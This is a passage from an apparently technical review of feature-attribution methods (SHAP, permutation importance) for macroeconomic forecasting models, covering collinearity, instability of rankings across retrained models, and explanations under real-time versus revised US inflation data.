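| Shuffle production | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Shuffle production among months with the same employment | 2.0 | 0.38 |
| Drop production and refit | 1.0 | 0.19 |
| Shuffle both, keeping each month's pair together | 4.0 | 7.6 |
| Drop both and refit | 2.0 | 3.8 |

Even if the indicators were uncorrelated, shuffling production would raise the error twice as much as refitting the model without it. Shuffling replaces production with a random value, which adds its own variance to the error, while the refitted model uses the best available guess. The rest of the gap between 2.0 and 0.19 comes from production's overlap with employment. As with series A and B, a forecaster who looked only at how much the error rises when each series is dropped alone might discard both, which would raise the error by 3.8.

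The model in this example is exactly right everywhere, including in the shuffled months, but we can't expect that of a model that has learned from data. With a correlation of 0.9, production and employment differ by more than 1.34 standard deviations in only 0.3% of months, or about two months in a sample of 800. After shuffling, they differ by that much in 34% of months, or about 270. Shuffling interest rates could likewise pair the Treasury bill rate of 1981 with the inflation of 2015. The model then has to *extrapolate*, which means forecasting for conditions far from any it was trained on, and the importance score depends on how it happens to do so.

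Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, measured the effect in simulations. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise, and they trained linear regressions, random forests and neural networks on 2,000 observations. When the inputs were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for every model. After the first two inputs were given a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked these two above three others with the same weight, and often above one with a weight 20% larger. Linear regression still ranked the inputs correctly.

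A second simulation shows how this happens in a forest. The outcome depended only on $x_1$, while $x_2$ was irrelevant but highly correlated with $x_1$. The training data contained almost no cases with a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$. For such a case, each tree forecasts the average of the training cases that reach the same end point. In some trees these have high values of both inputs, and in others low values of both. Shuffling $x_2$ creates such cases, which changes the forest's forecast and makes the irrelevant input appear important. Neural networks failed in a different way, as networks trained on similar data agreed where there were observations but diverged widely elsewhere.

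More data reduced the exaggeration when the correlation was weak. At strong correlations, Hooker and Mentch still found some with 5,000 observations, several times as many as the monthly US record contains.

Marginal SHAP combines values from different months in the same way, so it also makes the model extrapolate. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from a standard dataset of 506 Boston neighbourhoods. A linear regression that included products of pairs of inputs predicted house prices well. For one observation with a price of $8,800 and a prediction of $6,000, the SHAP value of the property tax rate was +$448,000. The calculation had combined input values that never occur together, and some of the resulting predictions were close to minus $1 million.

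How reliable the ranking remains depends heavily on the type of model. A plain linear regression extrapolates along a straight line, so its ranking remains reliable. Products of inputs can grow without limit outside the data, as the house prices show. In the same data, shuffling exaggerated the importance of the leading inputs in a neural network but had much less effect on a random forest, whose predictions cannot leave the range of past outcomes. That limit prevents absurd predictions, but Hooker and Mentch's simulations show that a forest's ranking can still be wrong.

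Time series add another difficulty, because shuffling one lag of the oil price and leaving the next one in place creates price jumps that never happened. García-García and colleagues warn that simple permutation destroys the dependence of a series on its own past, and that the artificial data generated for LIME can contain interest rates that are impossible given earlier ones.

### A simulation by Bank of England staff

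Hooker and Mentch studied one pair of highly correlated inputs, whereas economic data usually contain many weak correlations and a few strong ones. Cickovic and Serafino simulated that pattern in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog. They generated two data sets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs. The inputs were independent in the first data set and correlated in the second, where the median absolute correlation between two inputs was about 0.20. In both data sets, the outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise.

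They trained a linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network on each data set. Then they ranked the inputs with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average forecast changes with one input. They compared the order of the top ten inputs with that of the weights that had generated the data, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orders are identical. They repeated everything 500 times.

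Agreement was close to 1 for every method when the inputs were independent, but median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 when they were correlated, and it was negative in some runs. In many runs, one of the three most important inputs dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten. Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods become unreliable under realistic conditions and can hide what drives a model's behaviour.

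The simulation does not establish that conclusion about the model, because it judges attributions against the weights that generated the data, while an attribution method explains the fitted model. If a forest learned to rely on the wrong one of two correlated inputs, a perfectly faithful explanation would rank that input first and score badly. The comparison therefore mixes errors in the explanation with errors in what the model learned.

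For linear regression, the formulas for marginal SHAP values and permutation importance use only the fitted coefficients and the spread of each input, not the correlation between inputs. With 50,000 rows, the coefficients should also be precise. If the noise and the inputs all have variance one, and the other 49 inputs explain 90% of the variation in a given input, its coefficient has a standard error of only about 0.014. SHAP and permutation importance should then reproduce the order of the weights almost perfectly, unless some weights are nearly equal. If their agreement with the weights fell for linear regression too, the cause would have to be something else, such as much larger noise or inputs with different spreads. The post gives one range for all the models together and does not compare the explanations with the fitted coefficients.

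An analyst could separate the two kinds of error by applying the same methods to the equation that generated the data, which requires no training. Hooker and Mentch report that permutation importance does not exaggerate the importance of correlated inputs when applied to that equation. They found distortions when they applied it to flexible models trained on the data. Extrapolation was only one cause, since the trained forests also split more often on the two correlated inputs.

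Besides the generating weights, another sensible benchmark is how much unique information each input carries. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated this for the same ten-input equation. The first and third inputs have equal weights, but when the first has a correlation of 0.9 with the second, its unique importance is 0.033, compared with 0.176 for the third. A method that measured unique information perfectly would therefore rank the third input above the first, despite their equal weights.

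It is still risky to treat the top-ranked indicators as the main drivers of inflation or unemployment, because both the model and the explanation have to be right. In the simulation, the combination often failed even when the true relation was a simple sum and the data were far more plentiful than in macroeconomics.

### Remedies

#### Grouping correlated indicators

Treating production and employment as one player removes the disagreement in the first example. Both versions of SHAP give the pair the full credit of 1, because they differed only in how they divided it. Grouping also helps with permutation importance. Shuffling the two series together preserves the relation between them and gives a joint importance of 7.6, which the single-indicator scores do not show.

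Aas and colleagues propose forming the groups from the data. They measure the rank correlation between each pair of inputs and merge the most similar ones step by step. In a model of mortgage defaults, they sorted 28 inputs from customers' bank accounts into 12 groups and added up the SHAP values within each.

With grouping, the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP still mattered. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk of default more than any other under conditional SHAP and lowered it more than any other under marginal SHAP, because the groups were still strongly correlated with each other. The same is likely in macroeconomic data grouped by subject, since output, jobs and spending all fall in a recession.

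Cickovic and Serafino also recommend reporting explanations by group, but they note that defining the groups can become a research task. Analysts should define the groups before they see the attributions, because merging or splitting a group can change its rank. Grouping also loses some detail. For example, a committee might learn that real activity raised the forecast by 0.4 points, but not whether production or employment was responsible. If the two have almost always moved together, the data contain little evidence on that question even without grouping.

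#### Estimating conditional SHAP

Conditional SHAP requires the distribution of the unknown indicators given each group of known ones. *shapr*, a software package by Jullum, Lingjærde and colleagues, offers several ways to estimate it. The simplest assumes that all inputs are jointly normal, so it needs only their means and covariances. Another gives more weight to past observations that resemble the one being explained. The package can also compute a single Shapley value for a group of inputs, and it has a separate function for time-series forecasts.

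In simulations by Aas and colleagues with ten skewed inputs, Kernel SHAP had an average error of 1.18, and the best of their methods reduced it to 0.20. The version of TreeSHAP that uses the training counts stored in the trees had the same error as Kernel SHAP, so economists who use it cannot assume that it has dealt with collinearity. Aas and colleagues measured these errors against the conditional SHAP values, which they took as the truth. Their test therefore shows that their software estimates conditional SHAP well, but not that conditional SHAP is the right thing to estimate. By Janzing and colleagues' definition, Kernel SHAP was already correct.

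The simulations also had 2,000 training observations for ten inputs. The current FRED-MD has 126 series, so even fitting a normal distribution requires estimating 8,001 variances and covariances from about 800 months that are not independent of one another. For methods that rely on similar past months, Sundararajan and Najmi point out that every indicator receives the same credit if no value in the current month has occurred before and the analyst accepts only exact matches. Accepting approximate matches avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how close a match has to be.

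By default, shapr keeps sampling groups of inputs until the sampling noise is small compared with the range of the SHAP values. This reduces only sampling error, so the values can still converge to the wrong answer if the assumed distribution is wrong. Conditional SHAP is realistic for ten indicators or ten groups of indicators, but much less so for a hundred separate series.

#### Shuffling only what the other indicators cannot predict

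*Conditional permutation* keeps the shuffled data realistic. The analyst predicts production from the other indicators, shuffles only the prediction errors across months, and adds them back to the predictions. In the second example, this raises the squared error by 0.38, compared with 2.0 under ordinary permutation.

Borgonovo and colleagues improved the method by first converting each input to a normal scale and converting it back afterwards, which keeps the new values within the range of the real ones. In the ten-input simulation, their results were close to the correct values for linear regression and the neural network, but less precise for the forest. In the house-price regression, the importance of land zoned for large plots fell from about 220, more than twice the variance of house prices, to 0.72. A second method they tested for creating realistic values reduced it only to 54, so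 two reasonable ways to avoid extrapolation gave results that differed by a factor of 75 on the same model.

The method also changes what the score means. The score measures what an indicator adds to all the others, so two nearly identical series both score close to zero, however much the model relies on them. An analyst should therefore also report the importance of the pair. Monthly data add another problem, because the prediction errors are often correlated from one month to the next, and shuffling them breaks that pattern.

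Hooker and Mentch also retrained the model on the shuffled data. This avoids extrapolation because the new model learns not to rely on the shuffled input. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation importance but low after retraining. As with dropping an indicator, the resulting ranking describes a new model rather than the original.

To check whether any of this is necessary, Borgonovo and colleagues plot the model's predictions on the shuffled data next to those on the real data. If shuffling produces inflation forecasts far outside the range of the model's previous forecasts, the importance scores mostly reflect extrapolation. The check cannot rule out extrapolation in a random forest, because its forecasts stay within that range even when they are wrong.

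#### Using fewer indicators

A forecaster can also remove overlapping series before training. In the second example, dropping employment raises the squared error by only 0.19. The refitted model is $1.9x_1$, and the permutation importance of production rises from 2.0 to 7.2. The ranking is now clear, but it depends on which series the forecaster kept. If the forecaster had dropped production instead, employment would have scored 7.2. Forecasters should therefore report, as part of the explanation, which series they left out and which of the remaining ones stand in for them.

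There is limited evidence that smaller sets of inputs give steadier explanations. Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, used Shapley-based methods to select the most important inputs in resampled data. For logistic regression, they compared simulated data with 53 inputs and data with 14. On a scale where 1 means the same selection every time, stability rose from 0.74 with 53 inputs to 0.82 with 14 for one method, and from 0.81 to 0.85 for another. They did not vary the correlation between the inputs, so the experiment cannot show whether removing overlap caused the improvement.

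The closest macroeconomic evidence is Buckmann and Joseph's comparison of ten hand-picked indicators with 97 FRED-MD series. Their models learned similar curves from the ten indicators but not from the 97 series, as one would expect if different models rely on different members of the same correlated set. But the larger set also had far more inputs for the same number of months, and the comparison does not separate that effect from collinearity. A direct test would keep the fitted unemployment model fixed and compare its marginal, conditional and grouped attributions month by month. Existing software can easily run this test with ten inputs.

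## Would a retrained model give the same ranking?

The remedies for collinearity explain one fitted model at a time, but forecasters retrain their models, often every year. A new random seed or a slightly different sample can produce a model that forecasts about as well but relies on different indicators.

### Equal accuracy, opposite rankings

Let $x_1$ again be the growth of industrial production and $x_2$ the growth of employment, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.9. The outcome $y$ is $x_1+x_2$ plus noise with variance 3.8. The sum $x_1+x_2$ also has variance 3.8, so even the best possible model explains only half of the variance of $y$.

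| Model | Variation explained | Permutation importance: production | Permutation importance: employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_2$ | 50.0% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| $1.5x_1+0.5x_2$ | 49.3% | 4.35 | 0.55 |
| $1.9x_1$ | 47.5% | 7.22 | 0 |
| $1.9x_2$ | 47.5% | 0 | 7.22 |

The last two models are equally accurate but have opposite rankings. More data would not help a forecaster choose between them, because neither is better. The second model is almost as accurate as the first, but production is eight times as important as employment in it.

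The statistician Leo Breiman called this the *Rashomon effect* in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. How much it matters depends on whether training produces such different models. A linear regression with plenty of data would come close to $x_1+x_2$. Lasso might keep only one of the two indicators, and boosted trees can also favour one.

### First-mover bias in gradient boosting

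In gradient boosting, each new tree fits the errors that the earlier trees left. If production and employment are almost equally useful for the first split, tiny differences in the sample decide which one the tree uses. If it uses production, it removes part of the signal that the two indicators share, which leaves less for employment to explain. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that production is then slightly more useful for fitting the remaining errors too. Later trees therefore keep splitting on it, and its SHAP values grow at the expense of employment's.

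This reinforcement does not always happen. In the example above, each indicator has a covariance of 1.9 with the outcome. Suppose the first boosting step fits a straight line in production and adds a tenth of it to the forecast. The remaining errors then have a covariance of 1.71 with production and 1.73 with employment, so the next step would choose employment. Boosted trees may behave differently, because trees fit step functions instead of lines and real samples contain chance patterns.

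To test this, Caraker and colleagues simulated 5,000 observations of 50 indicators in ten groups of five. The outcome was a weighted sum of the group averages plus noise, so the members of a group mattered equally. At each level of correlation within the groups, they drew new data and trained new models 50 times. They measured stability as the average rank correlation between the SHAP rankings from different runs:

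| Source of the ranking | Stability, correlation 0 | Stability, correlation 0.9 | Stability, correlation 0.95 | Forecast error, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 tuned models | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.952 | 0.61 |
| One model with about 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.927 | 0.73 |
| Average over 30 models with different seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.980 | 0.58 |
| Average over about 12 models with varied settings | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.59 |

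All the stability figures are high because the groups had very different weights, so they were easy to tell apart. The top of the ranking was much less stable. At a correlation of 0.9, the top fives from two runs overlapped by about 55% on average for the best-of-30 method, compared with 92% for averaging over seeds.

Caraker and colleagues see the poor result of the 15,000-tree model as strong evidence for first-mover bias, because a longer sequence of trees gives the first indicator chosen more time to build up importance. But this model was also the least stable when the indicators were uncorrelated, and it had the largest forecast errors at every level of correlation. Overfitting could explain much of the difference. A more direct test tracked a group of five equally important indicators. Adding trees to a single model concentrated the importance on fewer of them, while adding separately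 trained models did not. This fits first-mover bias, although longer training also fits more noise. The success of averaging does not identify the cause either, because averaging reduces random variation from any source.

### The impossibility theorem

The conflict between the production model and the employment model is an example of a more general problem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of collinear indicators can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. A ranking is faithful if it places one indicator above another whenever the model's attributions do. It is stable if it is identical, not just similar, for every model that training could produce. It is complete if it orders every pair of indicators, without ties.

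Suppose training can produce one model that relies more on production and another that relies more on employment. A complete ranking must place one variable above the other, say production above employment. If the ranking is stable, that order holds for both models. But a ranking faithful to the second model must place employment above production, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful at once.

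The proof depends mostly on the premise that two such models exist. It does not use correlation, but correlation matters because it makes such pairs likely. Caraker and colleagues show that the premise holds when two indicators are interchangeable in the data and the training algorithm treats them alike. Every model that ranks production higher then has an equally accurate counterpart that ranks employment higher, and random training produces each order half the time.

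Real indicators are seldom interchangeable. Let $\Delta$ be the average difference in importance between two indicators across retrained models, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that difference. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, the share of models that reverse the usual order is

$$\text{flip rate}=\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The flip rate is 50% when the indicators are equally important on average, 16% when $\Delta$ equals $\sigma$, and 2.3% when $\Delta$ is twice $\sigma$. A ranking can therefore be nearly stable even though the theorem rules out perfect stability.

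#### What the computer checked

Caraker and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The 305 theorems and lemmas use 16 axioms, but the impossibility theorem needs only the premise about two models and none of the axioms. While writing the proofs in Lean, they found two contradictions in their original assumptions.

Their results on how unevenly boosting divides importance need more assumptions. One is that an indicator's importance is proportional to the number of splits that use it. Another is that, when two indicators have correlation $\rho$, the one chosen first gets $1/(2-\rho^2)$ of the splits. At a correlation of 0.9, that is 84% of the splits, more than five times the other indicator's share.

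Simulations gave much smaller differences. At a correlation of 0.9, the leading indicator had 1.3 to 2.5 times as many splits as the others, depending on tree depth. Importance was also not proportional to the number of splits. In models of breast cancer data, the standard deviation of importance per split was 35% of the average for trees with a single split and 66% for trees six levels deep. The proofs are correct, but their assumptions describe real boosting only roughly, so the formulas give an order of magnitude at best.

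### How often do rankings change?

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets using XGBoost, a widely used gradient boosting program, and changed only the random seed between models. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair of indicators with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 indicators and 93% among larger ones.

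A ranking counts toward the 68% if it contains even one unstable pair, so the figure does not mean that 68% of rankings are wrong. Caraker and colleagues call it a conservative lower bound, since a test with 20 models would detect a pair with a true flip rate of 10% only about a third of the time. But chance can also inflate the figure. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold, and among ten such independent pairs, there is a 54% chance that at least one will. Large datasets have many pairs, which may explain part of their high rate.

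Permutation importance was less stable than SHAP. In the breast cancer data, which have 30 measurements for each of 569 tumours, 396 of the 435 pairs of inputs had a flip rate above 10% under permutation importance, compared with 180 under SHAP. Fixing the seed does not remove the instability. Without random sampling of rows or inputs, XGBoost produced the same model every time, but training it on different random selections of 80% of the rows still left 45 pairs unstable.

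#### Evidence from credit

Correlation between inputs does not by itself make a ranking unstable. In 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an online lender, Caraker and colleagues found three pairs of correlated inputs but no instability. The borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, so retraining never reversed their order.

The outcome was different when correlated inputs also had similar importance. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with five correlated types of income, researchers trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal would have depended on which model the lender used.

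*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compares the SHAP rankings of 100 XGBoost models trained on 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card accounts, using the same settings but different seeds. The models were almost equally good at predicting default. The study measures agreement between their rankings with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings.

Kendall's W was 0.98 for all 79 inputs and 0.93 for the top five. The credit limit ranked first in 96 of the 100 models. For six inputs of middling importance, W was only 0.34, and one of them ranked anywhere from 15th to 61st. The researchers picked those six because their ranks varied most, so 0.34 describes the worst cases rather than mid-ranked inputs in general. The overall W was high despite these cases because many unimportant inputs stayed near the bottom in every model.

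#### Evidence from time series

The only time-series test by Caraker and colleagues uses artificial data. They generated five series in which each value depends partly on the previous one, and derived 30 inputs from them, such as moving averages. Across 50 XGBoost models, 8 of the 30 pairs of inputs derived from the same series were unstable. One series and its five-period average had a correlation of 0.996, and two models disagreed about their order half the time.

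Pairs derived from unrelated groups of series had a higher average flip rate (14%) than pairs from the same series (9%), so collinearity is not the only cause of unstable rankings. Two uncorrelated indicators can also change places if their importance is similar.

### Variation without retraining

Even for a fixed model, SHAP values can change from one run to the next if the calculation uses a random sample. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of this sampling from the effect of retraining, using four datasets and five types of model, from decision trees to neural networks. In one set of runs, they kept the trained model and drew five different background samples of 100 observations. In another, they kept the explanation settings and retrained the model with different seeds.

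Retraining generally caused more disagreement than the choice of background data in the two small datasets (392 and 988 observations), while the choice of background data caused more in the two large ones (about 45,000 each). In one of the large datasets, two explanations of the same prediction by the same neural network had different leading inputs 43% of the time. In the small datasets, the leading input for that type of network stayed first in about 96% of the runs with a fixed model.

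Caraker and colleagues found a similar pattern in the breast cancer data. When they recomputed Kernel SHAP for one neural network with different backgrounds of 50 observations, 11% of the pairs were unstable, and this fell to 4% with backgrounds of 200. When they trained 20 new networks, 87% were unstable. Bank of England staff had already described the problem in a 2023 working paper on the fragility of deep-learning models. Networks that differed only in details such as the random seed made similar predictions but had different explanations, while simpler interpretable models with similar accuracy had stable explanations.

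For a short monthly dataset, a forecaster can therefore expect retraining to matter more than the background sample. If the model is fast enough, using every training month as the background removes the variation due to sampling. Using cluster centres as the background also makes the results steadier, but it can change the explanation. For a decision tree on one of the large datasets, Hwang and colleagues compared the top three inputs with those from the full background. The difference exceeded a benchmark based on randomly perturbed rankings in 89% of comparisons with cluster centres and 6% with random backgrounds. Buckmann and Joseph used 25 cluster centres in their unemployment study, so repeated runs could agree closely and still differ from an explanation based on all the training months.

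### Averaging over many retrained models

If retrained models disagree by chance, a forecaster can train many of them and average their attributions. With $M$ independently trained models, the standard deviation of the average difference between two indicators falls to $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$. The chance that the average puts them in the wrong order is then about $\Phi(-\Delta\sqrt{M}/\sigma)$, and keeping it below 5% requires

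$$M\ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

If $\Delta$ is half of $\sigma$, 11 models are enough. If it is a tenth of $\sigma$, the forecaster needs 271.

Averaging helped most where the inputs overlapped strongly and the sample was small. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, the stability of rankings for the breast cancer data rose from 0.38 for the best of 30 models to 0.86 with averaging over seeds. It reached 0.93 with DASH, the paper's own method, which also varies the models' settings and picks accurate models that rely on different inputs. For house prices in 20,640 Californian districts, with only eight inputs, averaging over seeds raised stability from 0.969 to 0.977.

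Ranking very similar inputs reliably can take many more models. In the breast cancer data, the perimeter and area of the tumour cells had a correlation of 0.98, and their order still reversed 30% of the time when importance was averaged over 25 models. Caraker and colleagues report no reversals with 50 models, but they trained only 50 in total, so they had no second set to compare. Their formula implies a reversal rate of about 14%.

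#### What averaging gives up

When two indicators are interchangeable, their attributions converge when averaged across retrained models, and the forecaster reports a tie. The ranking is then stable but incomplete. Caraker and colleagues recommend treating two indicators as tied unless their average difference is at least 1.96 times its standard error, and suggest five models for a first check. A pair that passes this test is unlikely to have an average difference of zero, but individual models may still order the two differently. With five models and a result exactly at the threshold, about 19% of retrained models would reverse the order.

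The average may also fail to describe any of the models. If a forecaster averages the attributions of $1.9x_1$ and $1.9x_2$, production and employment receive equal importance, although each model uses only one of them. If a committee's forecast came from the production model, the average would wrongly attribute part of it to employment.

The forecaster can avoid this by averaging the forecasts too. The averaged model, $0.95x_1+0.95x_2$, explains 49.9% of the variation, more than either model alone. If the SHAP values for every model are computed with the same background data, those of the averaged model are exactly the averages of the individual models' values. In a month when production is 1 and employment is −1, the separate forecasts are 1.9 and −1.9, and the average forecast is zero, with contributions of +0.95 from production and −0.95 from employment.

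Permutation importance does not average in this way. Production's importance averages 3.6 across the two models but is 2.0 in the averaged model, so the forecaster has to recompute it for that model. For SHAP, the forecaster should average the signed values before taking absolute values, because contributions with opposite signs partly cancel in the averaged forecast.

Buckmann and Joseph's unemployment forecasts are averages of this kind. Random forests also average over independently trained trees. In the breast cancer data, forests had a stability of 0.92, close to the best result. But in the simulations with a correlation of 0.9, their forecast errors were more than 50% larger than those of averaged boosting models, so a forest may give a stable ranking but less accurate forecasts.

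### From thousands of borrowers to a few hundred months

None of these studies retrained models on real macroeconomic series. The credit results suggest that a clearly dominant indicator can keep its rank, but a lender with 30,000 accounts can estimate the differences between inputs much more precisely than an economist with 800 months of data. If $\sigma$ shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a difference of three $\sigma$ with 30,000 accounts would be only about half of $\sigma$ with 800 observations, and the flip rate would rise from 0.1% to 31%. The first models in a walk-forward test have even less data, such as about 370 observations for a model trained on monthly US data from 1959 to 1989.

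Because twelve-month changes overlap, 800 months contain only about 67 non-overlapping periods. With 67 independent observations from the production and employment example, the estimated coefficient on employment would have a standard error of 0.55, when its true value is 1. An economist could hardly tell whether employment belonged in the model. The problem is worse with the 126 series in FRED-MD, which include many more pairs that can swap places in the ranking.

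Averaging over seeds cannot make up for a short history. Caraker and colleagues combined seven simulated datasets with seven model seeds and measured how much each contributed to the variation in importance. For the best of 30 models, seeds accounted for 41% of the variation and datasets for 38%. Averaging with DASH reduced the variation from seeds by 86%, but the variation from datasets by only 31%. Economists have only one history, so they can average over models but not over different sets of recessions and oil shocks. The steady ranking that Buckmann and Joseph found across ten seeds therefore doesn't show that the ranking would hold under a different history.

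Random subsampling can also make a ranking from monthly data look more stable than it is. Leaving out a random fifth of the months removes less information than leaving out a random fifth of the borrowers in a credit dataset, because most of the neighbouring months stay in the sample and contain nearly the same information. Leaving out whole blocks of years, such as one recession at a time, is a harder test. If industrial production ranked first only in models trained on the 2008 crisis, retraining with new seeds would not reveal it.

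## Do the explanations hold over time and after data revisions?

An attribution can change from one year to the next because of randomness in training, because the indicators take new values, or because the forecaster refits the model on a longer sample. The economy may also change, so that the same rise in the oil price leads to more inflation than it used to. A chart of SHAP values over time mixes these causes, so a movement in the chart need not reflect a change in the economy.

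### Separating the causes of a change

Suppose a linear model forecasts inflation partly from the growth of the oil price. Each percentage point of oil-price growth adds 0.10 points to the forecast. Oil prices rose by 2% a year on average in the training sample and by 12% this year, so oil's SHAP value is 0.10 × (12 − 2) = 1.0. Ten years later, the forecaster has refitted the model. The coefficient is now 0.15, the average is 4%, and oil prices have just risen by 24%, which gives 0.15 × (24 − 4) = 3.0. To find out why the contribution grew by 2 points, the forecaster can run each model on each year's oil price:

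| | Oil price up 12% | Oil price up 24% |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Refitted model | 1.2 | 3.0 |

The new oil price adds 1.2 points under the old model, and the refit adds 0.2 at the old oil price. The remaining 0.6 appears only when both change, because a steeper model reacts more to a larger shock. Shapley's rule splits this 0.6 equally, attributing 1.5 points to the oil price and 0.5 to the refit.

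The table can't show whether the economy changed, because SHAP values are computed without using outcomes. The coefficient may have risen because oil now matters more for inflation, or because the refitted model picked up chance patterns in the new data. To find out which, the forecaster can keep running the old model and regress recent outcomes on its contributions, as in the Shapley regression. If a point of oil-price growth now raises inflation by 0.20 points, the regression coefficient on the old model's oil contributions will be close to 2. If the true effect is still 0.10, it will be close to 1, and the refitted model overstates the effect. A regression coefficient of 2 could also mean that the old model never learned the full effect, so the forecaster should check that the regression coefficient was close to 1 in the first years after training.

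Refitted models also respond slowly to changes in the economy. Suppose the effect of oil was 0.10 for 360 months and 0.20 for the next 36, while the average and volatility of oil-price growth stayed the same. A linear model trained on all 396 months would learn a coefficient of about 0.11. An attribution that stays steady across refits is therefore weak evidence that the economy has not changed.

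Unusual data can change the ranking of indicators even when the model stays the same, as Chapman and Desai's estimates of Canadian GDP show. They fitted one gradient boosting model to data from March 2005 to December 2020 and ranked its indicators for two periods. Over the whole sample, the value of cheques and other paper payments ranked first and the latest available GDP growth second. From March to December 2020, paper payments and debit-card payments contributed much more, while past GDP growth lost its importance. Each tree in the model had only one split, so an indicator's contribution depended only on its own value, and the whole change came from unusual values in the pandemic months. Past GDP growth contributed little because Canada publishes GDP about two months late, so the estimate for April 2020 used the figure for February, before the collapse.

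In the same data, the relationship between GDP and automated credits, which include wages and government benefits, reversed during the pandemic. Both fell in the financial crisis of 2008, but from April 2020 automated credits rose while GDP collapsed, because the government was paying benefits to people affected by the pandemic. In a model that had learned the 2008 relationship, the rise in credits would have pushed the GDP forecast up. A change in measurement can look like a change in the economy. In 2012, Canada began to process government deposits in a separate payment stream, and the recorded value of automated credits suddenly dropped. Chapman and Desai added the two streams back together before training.

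### Explaining each forecast with the model that made it

Nobody could have used Chapman and Desai's explained model in April 2020, because it had learned from the rest of that year. Explanations computed on the training sample always have this problem: the model already knows the outcomes of the months it explains, and usually those of later months too. A flexible model may also have overfitted those months. A *walk-forward explanation* avoids both problems:

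1. Pick a forecast date and take the data as they stood on that date.
2. Train the model only on outcomes known by then.
3. Draw the SHAP background from the same training sample.
4. Forecast from the current indicators and compute the SHAP values of that one forecast.
5. Store the signed values, the baseline and the model. Then move forward a month and repeat.

The global ranking again averages the absolute SHAP values, but each value comes from the model trained for that forecast date, so the ranking describes forecasts that someone could have made at the time. Storing the models also lets the forecaster fill in the table from the oil example for any two dates.

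The way SHAP values are calculated can change which indicator ranks first. In *Forecasting in the Fog*, Agyekum and Obese (2026) forecast US consumer price inflation three months ahead with a random forest and calculated SHAP values in two ways. On revised data, payroll growth ranked first when they explained a single forest on its own training sample, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.60. In the walk-forward calculation, it ranked third, with a value of 0.21. The value for the unemployment rate rose from 0.01 to 0.07. Overfitting may not explain all of these gaps, because the walk-forward average covers fewer dates and includes forests trained on much shorter samples.

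### US inflation with real-time and revised data

Agyekum and Obese's main question was whether data revisions matter. From ALFRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' archive of data vintages, they built two versions of the same nine indicators for 2000 to 2026. One contains the figures available at the time and the other today's revised figures. The indicators include two measures of inflation: the consumer price index (CPI) and the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which the Federal Reserve prefers. Both versions have the same target, CPI inflation as now published, and each produced 208 walk-forward forecasts at the three-month horizon. These are the five largest scores on either version:

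| Indicator | Real-time data: mean absolute SHAP | Rank | Revised data: mean absolute SHAP | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current CPI inflation | 0.834 | 1 | 0.223 | 2 |
| Payroll growth | 0.332 | 2 | 0.214 | 3 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.107 | 3 | 0.072 | 5 |
| GDP growth | 0.059 | 5 | 0.117 | 4 |
| PCE inflation | 0.039 | 6 | 0.778 | 1 |

The importance score of PCE inflation is twenty times as high on revised data as on real-time data, but the forest's accuracy hardly changed. Its root mean squared error was 0.92 percentage points on real-time data and 0.90 on revised data, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). For the month with the highest inflation, 8.98%, it forecast 7.29% on real-time data and 7.38% on revised data. Both versions were less accurate than assuming that inflation would stay at its current rate, which gave an error of 0.81 points.

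Agyekum and Obese conclude that the forest relies on PCE inflation largely because it was trained on revised data. They argue that first releases of PCE inflation are unreliable, so a forest trained on them learns to use the CPI instead. As evidence, they report that revisions to annual PCE inflation have a standard deviation of 3.18 percentage points, compared with 0.10 for the CPI.

#### A probable data error

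A standard deviation of 3.18 points is hard to believe, because if first releases were typically wrong by 3 points, the Federal Reserve could hardly tell whether inflation was near its 2% goal. The largest PCE revision in the table, 11.1 points, is higher than any CPI inflation rate in the test period. The PCE index does get revised more than the CPI. The Philadelphia Fed's *Inflation Targeting and Revisions to Inflation Data* describes PCE revisions as continual and sometimes large, while the CPI changes mainly because of new seasonal adjustments. Croushore (2019), in *Revisions to PCE Inflation Measures*, found that economists can partly forecast the revision between the first release and the following year's annual update, and advises policymakers to allow for it.

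The most likely explanation is a change of scale. Statisticians set a price index to 100 in a reference year, and they move that year forward from time to time. In September 2023 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis moved it from 2012 to 2017 for both PCE prices and real GDP. BEA (2023) announced beforehand that the new reference year would not affect percentage changes, and confirmed this after the update. But a growth rate is unaffected only if both of the levels used to calculate it come from the same data vintage.

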